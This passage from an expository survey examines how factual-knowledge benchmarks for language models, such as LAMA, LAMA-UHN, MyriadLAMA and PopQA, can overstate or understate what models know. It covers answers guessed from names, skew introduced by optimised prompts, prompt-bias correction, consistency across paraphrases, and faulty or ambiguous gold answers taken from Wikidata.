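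The evidence is weaker for birthplaces. E-BERT was right on 47 percent of the deleted questions and only 20 percent of the kept ones, although it had entity vectors for over 98 percent of T-REx subjects. The deleted questions must therefore have been easier for some reason other than reading the name. One likely reason is that BERT mostly picks large cities when prompted for the city where a name is common, so the filter deletes questions about people born in large cities, whose birthplaces are also easier to guess.

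Over all 44 relations, the first filter, for names that contain the answer, lowered BERT-base's score by 6.9 points and did not lower E-BERT's. The second, for person names, lowered BERT-base's score by 2.1 points and E-BERT's by 1.0. This is strong evidence that names containing the answer inflated BERT-base's score, but perhaps half of its smaller drop from the person-name filter has some other cause.

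E-BERT's higher final score does not mean that BERT had stored more facts than it appeared to. The entity vectors add information from Wikipedia, and E-BERT did worse when the researchers left out the links between pages. A vector also identifies one entity, even when several people share a name.

### What the filters do not fix

LAMA-UHN removes names that reveal the answer to BERT, but other names may reveal it to another model. On native-language questions, BERT-base and KnowBert had similar scores before filtering, 72.2 and 73.4, but afterward BERT-base scored 45.8 and KnowBert 72.2. Part of that gap arises because the filter is based on BERT's associations, not KnowBert's. A newer model may also be able to guess answers from names that didn't help BERT. For example, a model that links the surname Ceccaldi with Corsica could guess "French" for a question that BERT's associations would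 get wrong.

Deleting questions also changes what the benchmark covers. The "manufacturer" relation shrinks from 2.9 percent of the T-REx questions to 0.7 percent. Poerner and colleagues average over relations, so its weight in their overall score stays the same, but its own score is now based on 191 questions instead of 982. Those 191 cover only products whose names don't include the maker's, so a score on them is weak evidence of how a model would do on products in general.

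The answers in LAMA-UHN are still skewed. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested BERT-base with LAMA's handwritten templates on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN. It scored 21.8, below the 23.8 obtained by always giving each relation's most common answer. On the unfiltered questions, BERT-base scored 31.1 and the most common answers scored 22.0. Part of the shortfall comes from poor templates, such as the one for citizenship, with which BERT-base still scored 0.

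The skew in answers also complicates the example of the French actors. Zhong's team report that "French" is the answer to 60 percent of LAMA's native-language questions. E-BERT answered "French" for all four actors, but a program that always gives the most common answer would do the same. E-BERT's score of 85.8 on the whole relation is better evidence because it is well above 60.

Zhong and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict many answers from the words in subjects' names. A benchmark needs both a filter for such names and a correction for skew in the answers, and the majority baseline has to be recalculated after filtering.

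### Name guessing in later models

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) updated the person-name filter in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Their test, built from Wikidata, requires a model to combine two facts, such as a person's country of birth and that country's national anthem. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the person's name alone, and dropped the fact if either guess was right. They kept Natalie Portman because neither model guessed that she was born in Israel. These two newer models catch more revealing names than BERT would, but the filter still depends on the associations of models other than the ones being tested.

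Saynova and colleagues argue that such datasets have to be made separately for each model. They took the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and asked the model in which city or country each person's name is common. For 175 facts (14 percent), the model's answer to the original question was among its top ten answers about the name. As in their pronoun test, the model may still have known these facts.

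To test models on invented people, the researchers generated fantasy names along with German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese ones, and removed any that matched a Wikidata label. GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the country of citizenship for Hirashima Hideyoshi, and Llama 2 7B gave South Korea for Ha Songmin. The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question, so these guesses were stable enough to look like knowledge.

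Their filters missed some clues. GPT-2 XL gave philosophy as the field of Nina Schopenhauer, an invented person, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. It also confidently assigned many invented cities to countries, and the researchers suspect that the sound of the names contributed. Their filter covers only people, as does LAMA-UHN's second filter.

Saynova's team then looked for differences inside the models between recalling a fact and guessing. They disrupted a model's internal representation of the subject, restored it piece by piece, and measured how much each piece brought back the original answer. A small classifier used these measurements to sort cases into four types: recalled facts, answers based on cues such as names, unsure guesses and ordinary text. It was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. However, the recalled facts were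 about well-known real subjects and the cue-based answers were about invented ones, so the classifier may partly have detected whether the name was familiar.

Name guessing can also keep a model from answering "I don't know." Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted attributes such as birth city. They trained small models on some of the profiles, then asked about people who were not in the training data. The stronger the link, the more often a model gave the attribute that usually went with the surname. Training models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the link grew stronger. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only about 1 billion parameters. Methods that detect false answers by the model's low confidence also became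 less reliable. The paper's tests on GPT-5 are not evidence about names, because they measure how often the entities in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles.

Recent models can infer a lot from a name. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, asked a language model to list famous people with the same or a similar name, then took a vote among their nationalities. This method picked the correct nationality from 99 countries 81.7 percent of the time, which was better than asking the model directly. If some of the test names belonged to famous people, the model may have recalled those people, so the figure could partly reflect factual knowledge.

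A name can even override what a prompt states. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), the prompt placed a man called Li Wei in Russia, but Mistral-7B answered based on the cultural origin of his name. This is a single case from a fairly small model.

*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It replaced invented names in its prompts with common real ones in several languages and found no consistent rise or fall in performance. But the people in those prompts were only part of the context, and the facts being tested were about something else. The result shows that a real name does not generally disturb recall, but it does not settle whether a model uses a person's name to guess that person's language or birthplace.

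No published study appears to measure how much revealing names add to the scores of the strongest 2026 models on Wikidata questions. Those models can recall far more facts than BERT could, so they have less need to guess about well-known people. The effect is probably largest for obscure subjects, where a model has little information besides the name.

### When a good guess counts as knowledge

Poerner and colleagues accept that reasoning from names is a useful ability, but they object to confusing it with factual knowledge.

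Whether such answers should count depends on what the score is for. If a developer wants to predict how often a chatbot will be right about cars, "Fiat" is a correct answer for the maker of the Fiat Multipla, however the model arrived at it. The inference is also sound, since carmakers usually put their own name on their cars. A person who had never heard of the Multipla could use the same rule, and it would be odd to call their answer merely lucky.

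If the score is meant to show which triples a model has stored, the answer "Fiat" should not count as evidence, because the model would give it for any car with "Fiat" in its name, including one that does not exist. Guesses based on people's names are less reliable and less specific. A model that relied on Jean Marais's first name would have answered "French" even if he had grown up speaking Italian.

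One way to tell the two apart is to replace the real subject with an invented one and keep every other word of the question the same. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs, with both entities of the same type, to study when models decline to answer. To test for name cues, the two names would also have to sound alike, so Jean Marais would be paired with an invented person whose name sounds equally French.

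If a model answers "French" with the same confidence for Marais and for invented people with similar names, the question can't show whether it knows his native language. It may know the fact, but it would have guessed "French" from the name anyway. A benchmark should therefore count the question as neither known nor unknown. If the model answers "French" for Ceccaldi but "Italian" for invented people with names like his, that is good evidence that it has learned something about him.

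## Wording the question and searching for better prompts

BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but it correctly completed "DirectX is created by ___" with "Microsoft". *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that a single handwritten template can miss facts that a model has stored. Other researchers then spent several years looking for templates that would miss fewer facts.

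### The lower-bound argument

Petroni's team had already used the same idea to defend LAMA's handwritten templates. The argument has three steps:

1. A model may have stored a fact and still fail to give it in response to a particular template.
2. A score obtained with one template therefore understates what the model has stored. It is a lower bound.
3. A template with a higher score has drawn out more stored facts, so it gives a tighter lower bound.

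The second step follows from the first only if we also assume that a model never answers correctly without having stored the fact. If lucky guesses also count, the score can be higher than the share of stored facts, so it isn't a lower bound.

Petroni and colleagues supported the argument with an analogy. If a database stores a relation under the name "works-for" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the database returns nothing and its accuracy is 0, even though it contains the facts. But BERT always ranks some word first, and that word may be right by luck. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) lists properties of databases that models tested in this way lack, including the ability to return no answer.

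### Mined, paraphrased and optimized prompts

Jiang's team collected new templates, or prompts, in two ways. First, they found Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple and kept the words that link them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "x was born in y". Second, they paraphrased existing templates by translating them into German and back. They then tested each candidate on a separate set of Wikidata facts and kept the best.

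For BERT-base, using the best single prompt for each relation raised P@1 on LAMA from 31.1 to 34.1, and a weighted combination of many prompts raised it to 39.6. Some small changes in wording had large effects. For example, replacing "plays in y position" with "plays at y position" added 23.2 points for that relation.

Jiang and colleagues also reported a second score that gives each distinct answer in a relation equal weight, however many questions it answers. Always giving the most common answer scores 22.0 on the usual measure but only 2.2 on this one. The combined prompts raised BERT-base's score on the second measure from 22.8 to 26.6, less than half the gain on the usual measure. The single prompts that had gained three points on the usual measure did not improve the second score. This was an early sign that the new prompts helped mainly with common answers.

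Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense to a person. Their program places five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, and uses the same tokens for every subject in a relation. It improves them step by step:

1. Start with every trigger token blank.
2. Pick one trigger token and use the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would most increase the probability of the right answers to a batch of training facts.
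3. Try the most promising replacements and keep the best.
4. Repeat, and finally choose the prompt that does best on facts set aside for this purpose.

For the position an athlete plays, the program found the trigger tokens "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". The researchers reported scores of 42.9 with five trigger tokens and 43.3 with seven, and concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated.

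Zhong and colleagues went further with OptiPrompt, which doesn't use words at all. It searches directly for the most useful input vectors (768 numbers each in BERT-base), whether or not they correspond to any token. With BERT's own parameters fixed, it adjusts the prompt vectors v₁, …, vₘ to minimize

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(oᵢ | sᵢ, v₁, …, vₘ),

where the sum runs over n training facts with subjects sᵢ and objects oᵢ. The loss L is small when BERT gives the right objects high probabilities. Each relation had 800 training facts. When the search started from the vectors of LAMA's handwritten templates, BERT-base reached 48.6. AutoPrompt's published prompts scored 42.2 in the same evaluation.

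By the lower-bound argument, BERT-base had stored at least 48.6 percent of LAMA's facts, rather than the 31.1 percent that handwritten templates had shown.

### What training facts reveal about test facts

All these methods choose their prompts using training facts, none of which appear in the test. Researchers had assumed this was enough to keep the test fair. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born.

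Zhong's team tested the assumption with two programs that didn't use a language model. The first always gave the most common answer among a relation's training facts and scored 17.3 on LAMA. The second was a naive Bayes classifier, which also counts how often each word in a subject's name appears with each answer. It scored 24.6 overall and 62.0 on "manufacturer", where it learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It scored 59.6 on "member of", apparently because it learned that organizations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

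A prompt might pick up the same patterns. To test this, the researchers ran the searches on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing from text, so any correct answers must come from the prompt. OptiPrompt still got about 20 percent of LAMA's questions right, nearly all of them by making the network give the most common answer. On "native language" it scored 60.1 because the network answered "French" for everyone.

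AutoPrompt scored 0 on the random network, probably because searching over whole tokens is harder there. With the real BERT, however, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. Shin's team had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and training answers from the trigger tokens, but the prompt for "position held" still contained the word "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" to every question. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

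Even a natural-looking prompt can have this effect. LAMA's template for the same relation is "x has the position of y", and one of the prompts from Jiang's team adds only the word "a" before the blank. This raised BERT's share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, although only 27.3 percent of the gold answers are "bishop". BERT's score on the relation rose from 8.0 to 16.1.

Templates sometimes miss stored facts, but a prompt can also pick up a pattern from its training facts that produces correct answers on the test. A higher score may therefore mean that the prompt draws out more knowledge, supplies more of the answers itself, or both.

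### Easy facts and hard facts

To separate these possibilities, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if at least one of three control models predicted it after learning from the training facts. The controls were the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with all its parameters randomly initialized, and a BERT with only its token vectors randomly initialized. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

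| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best single prompt from Jiang's team | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of its apparent success was on questions that the controls could answer too. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones, so patterns like those the controls could learn do not explain all of its advantage.

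The 8.7-point gain is very uneven. The published scores for each relation show that about two-fifths of it comes from three relations: religion, where the score on hard facts rose from 1 to 53, continent (3 to 51) and citizenship (0 to 39). The handwritten templates had almost completely failed on these. The continent template, for instance, is "x is located in y", which doesn't specify that y is a continent. For Snowdon, BERT answered "Wales", which is true but counts as an error. On birthplaces, where the handwritten template is clear, OptiPrompt scored 14.0 and the template 14.4. On "capital of", OptiPrompt lowered the score from 73.7 to 56.9.

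These results support the first step of the lower-bound argument. Some handwritten templates were bad enough to hide much of what BERT could do. But the results don't show that BERT had stored every additional fact that OptiPrompt got right, because a prompt that makes BERT name a country also lets it guess the country from the sound of a person's name. BERT learned such associations in its original training. The controls mostly lack them, so they may class a fact as hard even though BERT can guess it. Zhong's team also warn that hard facts may be predictable from the training facts in ways the team did not test.

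Their results on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out many names that reveal the answer, partly address this worry. OptiPrompt scored 38.4 there and the handwritten templates scored 21.8, so its advantage does not come only from the names the filter removes. But the answers in LAMA-UHN are still skewed, and OptiPrompt can benefit from that skew.

A prompt found by search can also make an answer worse. Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt led BERT to place Snowdon in Antarctica, the most common answer for that relation.

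### Correcting for prompt bias

Prompt bias is a template's tendency to make a model favour certain answers whatever the subject. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured it by hiding the subject, as Cao's team had done. Given the template "x is affiliated with the ___ religion" with the subject hidden, BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90 percent.

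The researchers then tested a strategy of always giving the answer a prompt favours most. On LAMA, it scored 5.2 percent with handwritten templates, 13.5 with AutoPrompt and 16.5 with OptiPrompt. Other kinds of tuning also increase the bias. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) found that when the subject was hidden from the prompt, a model was right 5.2 percent of the time with LAMA's templates, and 12.8 to 15.9 percent of the time after tuning by three methods.

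Xu's team proposed a correction that works inside the model. Just before BERT chooses a word, it represents the blank as a vector. Let V(x) be this vector when the prompt includes the subject x, and V(·) the vector when the subject is hidden. The corrected vector is

V′(x) = V(x) − V(·).

BERT then ranks the possible answers using V′(x). For the religion of Albanians, the correction changed its answer from "Christian" to "Muslim", the gold answer. For the position of the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask, it changed "forward" to "goaltender".

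The next table shows BERT-base's scores before and after the correction on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI, whose answers are evenly distributed. The model chose from a list of answers of the right type, such as cities, so these scores cannot be compared with LAMA's usual 31.1.

| Prompts | LAMA, before | LAMA, after | WIKI-UNI, before | WIKI-UNI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
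| From Jiang's team | 38.1 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

After correction, OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates on LAMA fell from 12.6 points to 1.7. For BERT-large, the lead was still 6.4 points, so searching for better prompts had some benefit. On WIKI-UNI, every prompt scored higher without the bias, which shows that bias can also make a model appear to know less than it does.

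The lower scores on LAMA are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues treat them as the removal of inflated accuracy. They found that up to about 90 percent of the answers that became wrong after the correction were ones the prompt had favoured, as one would expect if the correction removed lucky guesses. But the same thing would happen if BERT had learned that a particular person was Christian and the subtraction pushed the right answer down the ranking. When the researchers removed questions whose answers the prompt favoured, the correction improved scores on LAMA as well. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because reducing the bias is likely to help on the questions that remain.

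The corrected score is therefore more useful for comparing prompts, and it does not measure what BERT has stored. If one prompt's advantage disappears after correction, as OptiPrompt's nearly did with BERT-base, the original advantage is poor evidence that the prompt retrieves more facts.

With handwritten templates, the same correction lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 51.9 to 48.4 on LAMA and raised it from 27.5 to 31.9 on WIKI-UNI. Prompt bias thus affected this 2023 model too, though its LAMA score fell proportionally less than BERT's.

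### Same fact, different answers

Searching for one best prompt reveals little about how a model's answers vary between prompts. Elazar's team studied this variation with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They gathered templates from LAMA, Jiang's collection and Wikipedia, wrote others themselves, and had experts check that the templates for each relation meant roughly the same thing.

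The ParaRel paper defines consistency as the share of template pairs for which a model gives the same answer about the same subject. A relation with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The paper measures consistency only on relations where each subject has one correct object, because a prompt like "Greece borders ___" has several correct answers. The model chooses only from the relation's gold answers, which makes agreement easier. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) keeps both restrictions in its revised version of ParaRel.

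BERT-large gave the same answer for 61.1 percent of pairs. It said that the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw "was born in" Amsterdam, which is correct, but that he "is native to" Madagascar and is a "Luxembourg-born person". How much it appeared to know depended heavily on the rule for combining answers:

- With LAMA's original templates, it was right on 48.1 percent of facts.
- It was right under at least one wording on 65.7 percent.
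- It was right under every wording on 29.5 percent.

Even the strictest rule does not isolate real knowledge. Always giving a relation's most common answer scores 23.1 under it, and this strategy is perfectly consistent because it gives the same answer however the question is worded. BERT-large scored only 6.4 points higher, and RoBERTa-large scored slightly lower, at 22.5.

Consistency alone is therefore not evidence of knowledge. BERT-large predicted under three different wordings that Microsoft made Yahoo! Messenger. For facts it got wrong under every wording, its answers still matched in 48.1 percent of pairs of wordings.

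Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base to give similar answers to paraphrases. Training on three relations raised its consistency on 25 others from 58.2 to 64.0 percent, and the share of facts it got right under every wording from 27.3 to 33.2 percent. When they left out the part of the training that rewards correct answers, consistency rose to 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent.

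### A hundred templates per relation

In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) extended the idea to generative models with MyriadLAMA. They wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and checked the results by hand, which gave 4,100 templates. They also used aliases for the subjects and accepted several gold answers where Wikidata or T-REx supplied them.

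Llama 3 8B, a model Meta released in 2024, was tested both without solved examples and with four that used the same relation and template as the question.

| Llama 3 8B, percent correct | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all templates | 34.3 | 72.7 |
| Best template for each relation | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| Right under at least one wording | 87.6 | 86.3 |

Without examples in the prompt, the choice of template could double the score, but with examples the best template scored less than five points above the average. One reason is that this version of Llama 3 was not trained to follow instructions. The task was to replace a mask in a sentence with one word, and without examples the model gave a one-word reply only 16 percent of the time. The low average is therefore partly due to replies in the wrong format rather than missing knowledge.

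The examples may also have helped by revealing which answers are common. Four examples from unrelated relations, which show the format but not the type of answer, raised the average to only 52.1. Examples from the same relation with different templates raised it to 68.7. These same-relation examples also show what type of answer the question calls for, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

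Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of template, but only when the prompt included solved examples. In a smaller test with the five handwritten templates and four examples, Llama 3 70B averaged 82.1 percent. When the researchers repeatedly drew templates at random, its highest and lowest scores were 1.4 points apart, compared with 1.9 for the 8B model. Even when a model's average is stable, its answers about individual facts can change with the wording. With examples, the 8B model got 86.3 percent of facts right under at least one wording, almost 14 points above its average.

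Zhao and colleagues treat the "at least one wording" figure as an approximate upper limit on the facts a model contains. They conclude that models hold more knowledge than even the best template reveals. Some of the gap probably is knowledge, for the same reason that better templates helped BERT with citizenship. But this reading again assumes that a correct answer shows a stored fact, and here the assumption is especially risky. MyriadLAMA has about 263 prompts per question on average, counting both templates and aliases. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and has a 1 percent chance of guessing right each time. If the guesses were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

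1 − 0.99²⁶³ ≈ 0.93.

Real guesses are far from independent, because a model tends to repeat the same answers, so the true effect is smaller. The researchers did not report how often the prompts would produce a wrong answer chosen in advance, such as another person's birthplace, so the size of the effect is unknown. That control would show how many of the successes were probably luck. Using the best template for each relation has a milder version of the same problem, because the researchers chose each template by its test score and also used whichever name for the subject worked best.

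Averaging over many templates avoids this problem and reduces the influence of any one template's bias. With the subject hidden, one template for "instance of" gave "science" a probability of 52.8 percent, but the average over all templates was 8.3 percent. However, bad templates pull the average down, as they did for Llama 3 without examples.

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how much rewording changes the factual answers of the strongest models of 2026. Those models are much better at following instructions and should misunderstand fewer templates, but that alone would not make their answers about obscure subjects stable.

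## Wrong, outdated and missing answers in the source graph

A model can answer a question correctly and still score 0 because the gold answer is wrong. The gold answers in LAMA and PopQA come from Wikidata, so they share its errors and gaps.

### Five kinds of faulty gold answer

Many of the best examples come from an audit by Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. This benchmark has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, 557 of them from Wikidata. Li checked the hardest Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and other sources.

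Some of the triples were false. Wikidata dated the founding of Makran Medical College to 2015, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Wikidata also listed Susse Frères, the foundry that cast the bronze, as the "creator" of Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*.

Other triples were out of date. The streaming company Roku moved from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019, but Wikidata still listed Los Gatos as its headquarters. Converting a Wikidata statement into a triple can also make it outdated. The triple leaves out any dates attached to the value, so a correctly dated statement about the past can become a false statement about the present.

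A set of gold answers can be correct but incomplete. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a set that lists guitar but not piano among the instruments John Lennon could play. Similarly, the Cinémathèque de Tanger had three founders, so a question that accepts only one of them penalizes a model for naming either of the others.

The subject's name can also fit several entities. "In what year was Putnam founded?" was meant to be about the town in Connecticut, but it could also refer to Putnam County, Florida.

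Finally, people can disagree about the fact itself. Wikidata placed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it.

A well-informed model can lose a point in any of these five cases. A benchmark builder can correct a false answer, put a date in the question, accept more answers, or add "in Connecticut" after "Putnam". Li dropped the question about who owns Loaita Cay because ownership is disputed and no correction would fix it.

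### A missing triple is not a false one

If Wikidata had no triple linking John Lennon to the piano, this would only show that nobody had added one. Treating missing facts as unknown is called the open-world assumption, and treating them as false is called the closed-world assumption. The closed-world assumption works for an airline's passenger list, where anyone not listed has no seat, but not for an encyclopedic database that volunteers are still filling in.

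*When Not to Trust Language Models* scores PopQA answers under the closed-world assumption, so a true answer missing from Wikidata counts as an error, just like an invented one.

Missing triples do little harm for relations with only one correct answer, such as "father" or "place of birth". If Wikidata lists a person's biological father, every other answer is wrong, and if it lists nobody, PopQA has no question about that person's father. But a film can have several producers or screenwriters, and a person can have several occupations. For these relations, a correct answer can be marked wrong because Wikidata doesn't list it. The problem is probably worse for obscure subjects, because fewer editors have worked on their entries.

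Benchmark builders can also lose correct answers that the graph does contain. LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA without names that reveal the answer, has 27,106 triples for 24,643 combinations of subject and relation. When Zhao and colleagues looked up the same combinations in T-REx, they found about 6,900 correct answers missing from the test, which raised the total to 34,048. This comparison doesn't count answers missing from T-REx or Wikidata, so the true number is probably higher.

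Some benchmark builders choose their questions to limit the problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) keeps entities whose entries show signs of careful editing, such as an unbroken series of yearly records. It also keeps political offices that only one person holds at a time. *PolyFact* (2026), a test in 12 languages, leaves out "employer" because people have many jobs, so any single gold answer would be arbitrary. Well-edited entries are likely to be about better-known subjects, however, so a test that selects them may reveal less about the long tail.

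Evidence from a related task suggests that missing answers can be common among apparent errors. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) studied models that extract facts from documents. Two other models reviewed samples of the extracted facts that the benchmark had counted as wrong. They classified about 16 percent of those from GPT-4.1 and 21 percent of those from a Qwen model as supported by the document, although these facts were absent from the gold labels. No human checked these classifications, and the percentages are shares of apparent errors, not of all gold answers.

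### What T-REx's accuracy figures measure

The accuracies that Elsahar and colleagues report for their three matching methods (0.98, 0.96 and 0.88) measure how often the text expresses the T-REx triple, not how often the triple is true.

The text and the triple can both be wrong or out of date even when they agree. T-REx uses a copy of Wikidata from May 2017, when Roku was still in Los Gatos. A triple with that location would have been true then, and a Wikipedia sentence with the same location would have been a correct match. A benchmark that uses the triple today without a date would have the wrong city as its answer.

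A badly matched triple can still be true. The sentence about David Bowie's birth in London isn't evidence of where Margaret Mary died, but she may well have died in London. The accuracy figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of true triples.

The matching still gives some assurance that a model trained on Wikipedia had a chance to learn the fact. Benchmarks that take triples directly from Wikidata lack this assurance. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, 2026) examined InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its answers come from Wikidata, but the systems tested on it search Wikipedia articles. A language model read the article about each question's subject and found no support for the gold answer in about 22 percent of cases. The figure was about 1 percent for E-VQA, another picture benchmark,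 whose builders took the answers from the articles themselves.

An unsupported answer may be true. One InfoSeek question has "10 foot" as the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial, but the article doesn't mention the elevation. Such a question is still a poor test of what models remember. If the number appears almost nowhere except in Wikidata, a wrong answer is weak evidence of how well the model remembers what it has read.

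### Names that fit several subjects

PopQA's templates refer to the subject only by name. If two films have the same title, a question about the director doesn't identify which film is meant. The gold answer is the director of the film whose triple the builders happened to sample.

Shared names mostly cause errors on obscure subjects. A model asked when Norwich was founded will assume the question is about the city in England. If it's about Norwich, Vermont, the model will get it wrong even if it knows the history of both places. Shared names can therefore make a model seem to know less about obscure subjects than about famous ones when it knows both equally well.

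Li found that about 12 percent of the hardest Wikidata questions had an ambiguous name. Almost every obscure painting shared its title with another work, and dozens of works are called "Madonna and Child". The audit led to 64 rewritten questions, most of which now include a detail such as a country or region. A later automated search of the whole benchmark flagged another 29 Wikidata questions whose subject had the same label as another item of the same type.

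Adding such details made many questions easier. About 30 percent of the candidates for the hardest level, which none of six reference models could answer, dropped two levels once the question identified its subject properly. Some of these questions had probably seemed hard only because the models answered about a different subject. But the details may also have made the answers easier to guess. For example, a university's country narrows down its likely founding date.

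Ambiguity also varies by relation. In *PolyFact*, GPT-4o checked 3,600 facts using web search, and people separately labelled 700. The model rated 13.3 percent of the facts ambiguous overall, with rates of 35 percent for country of origin and 25 percent each for place of birth and genre. The two main causes were shared personal names and reasonable disagreement about the genre of a song or film. PopQA also includes questions about birthplaces and genres, but they are worded differently and cover different subjects, so its ambiguity rates could be higher or lower.

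### Audits of older question sets

In the largest of these audits, *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked over 1,000 questions from 16 question sets built from several graphs. Researchers mostly use these sets to test systems that search a graph for answers. Two annotators reviewed each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked 300 questions from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the others.

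| Source graph | Share of sampled questions judged correct |
|---|---|
| Freebase | WebQSP 52%, CWQ 49.3%, ComplexQuestions 63.3%, GraphQuestions 70%, FreeBaseQA 98.7%, CFQ 71.7%, GrailQA 30% |
| Wikidata | CSQA 65% |
| Wikidata and another graph | KQA Pro 66.7%, QALD-9-Plus 63.3%, LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 (combined) 38.3% |
| DBpedia | QALD-9 61.7%, SimpleDBpediaQA 43.3% |
| Other graphs | MetaQA 20%, Dynamic-KGQA 45% |

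These figures are rough and contain small inconsistencies. With 60 questions, a result of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The paper's text gives 25 percent for MetaQA instead of 20, and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 rounds to 98.7 percent.

WebQSP and CWQ are built on Freebase, an older graph that has not been maintained since 2016. One WebQSP question asks who is president of Peru "now", and the gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office that year. The two sets' low scores therefore don't show that half of Wikidata is wrong, though they are sometimes taken as evidence about knowledge graphs in general.

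Many of the other faults come from how the questions and answers were collected, not from the graph. The questions in WebQSP came from Google's search suggestions, and crowd workers supplied the answers. One gold answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. Zhang and colleagues also counted poor questions as incorrect, such as "What inspired Michael Jackson to become a singer?" Another asks about the job of George Wilson, a name shared by a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip neighbour and several athletes. A benchmark that fills templates with triples avoids some of these faults, but its questions can still be ambiguous when people share a name.

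FreeBaseQA shows that the quality of the answers depends on more than the graph. It also uses Freebase, but its builders started with trivia questions that already had answers, matched them to triples and had people check the results. Its facts are also easy, and GPT-4o answered 90.4 percent of the questions correctly without access to the graph.

### Audits of questions built from Wikidata

Li's audit is closer to benchmarks like PopQA because it covers single Wikidata facts about obscure subjects. The paper says the audit covered all 557 Wikidata questions in the three hardest levels, but its breakdown lists only 341 in those levels. The audit led to 119 changes: 4 corrected answers, 64 rewritten questions and 51 replacements.

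While looking for replacements, Li checked new candidates on the web and recorded how many passed for each Wikidata property.

| Wikidata property | Pass rate | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth of a river | 100% | none reported |
| Founding year | about 95% | program extracted the wrong date |
| Director of a film | 67–100% | several films share a title |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | disputed territory |
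| Founder | 75% | an organization listed instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | foundry listed instead of the sculptor |
| Creator of a painting | about 70% | several paintings share a title |
| Screenwriter | 50% | author of the story listed instead |
| Headquarters | 25% | company has moved |

These rates rest on only about 120 checks, roughly a dozen per property, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures. It makes sense that rivers did better than companies, since a river's location rarely changes. Wikidata was not the source of most founding-year errors. For the George Eastman Museum, Wikidata had the correct year, 1947, but Li's program extracted 1905, which was the year for the building.

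PopQA also has questions about directors, screenwriters and countries. The table is a reason to check the screenwriter questions first, but it doesn't give PopQA's error rate, because Li looked at different subjects, which were generally very obscure.

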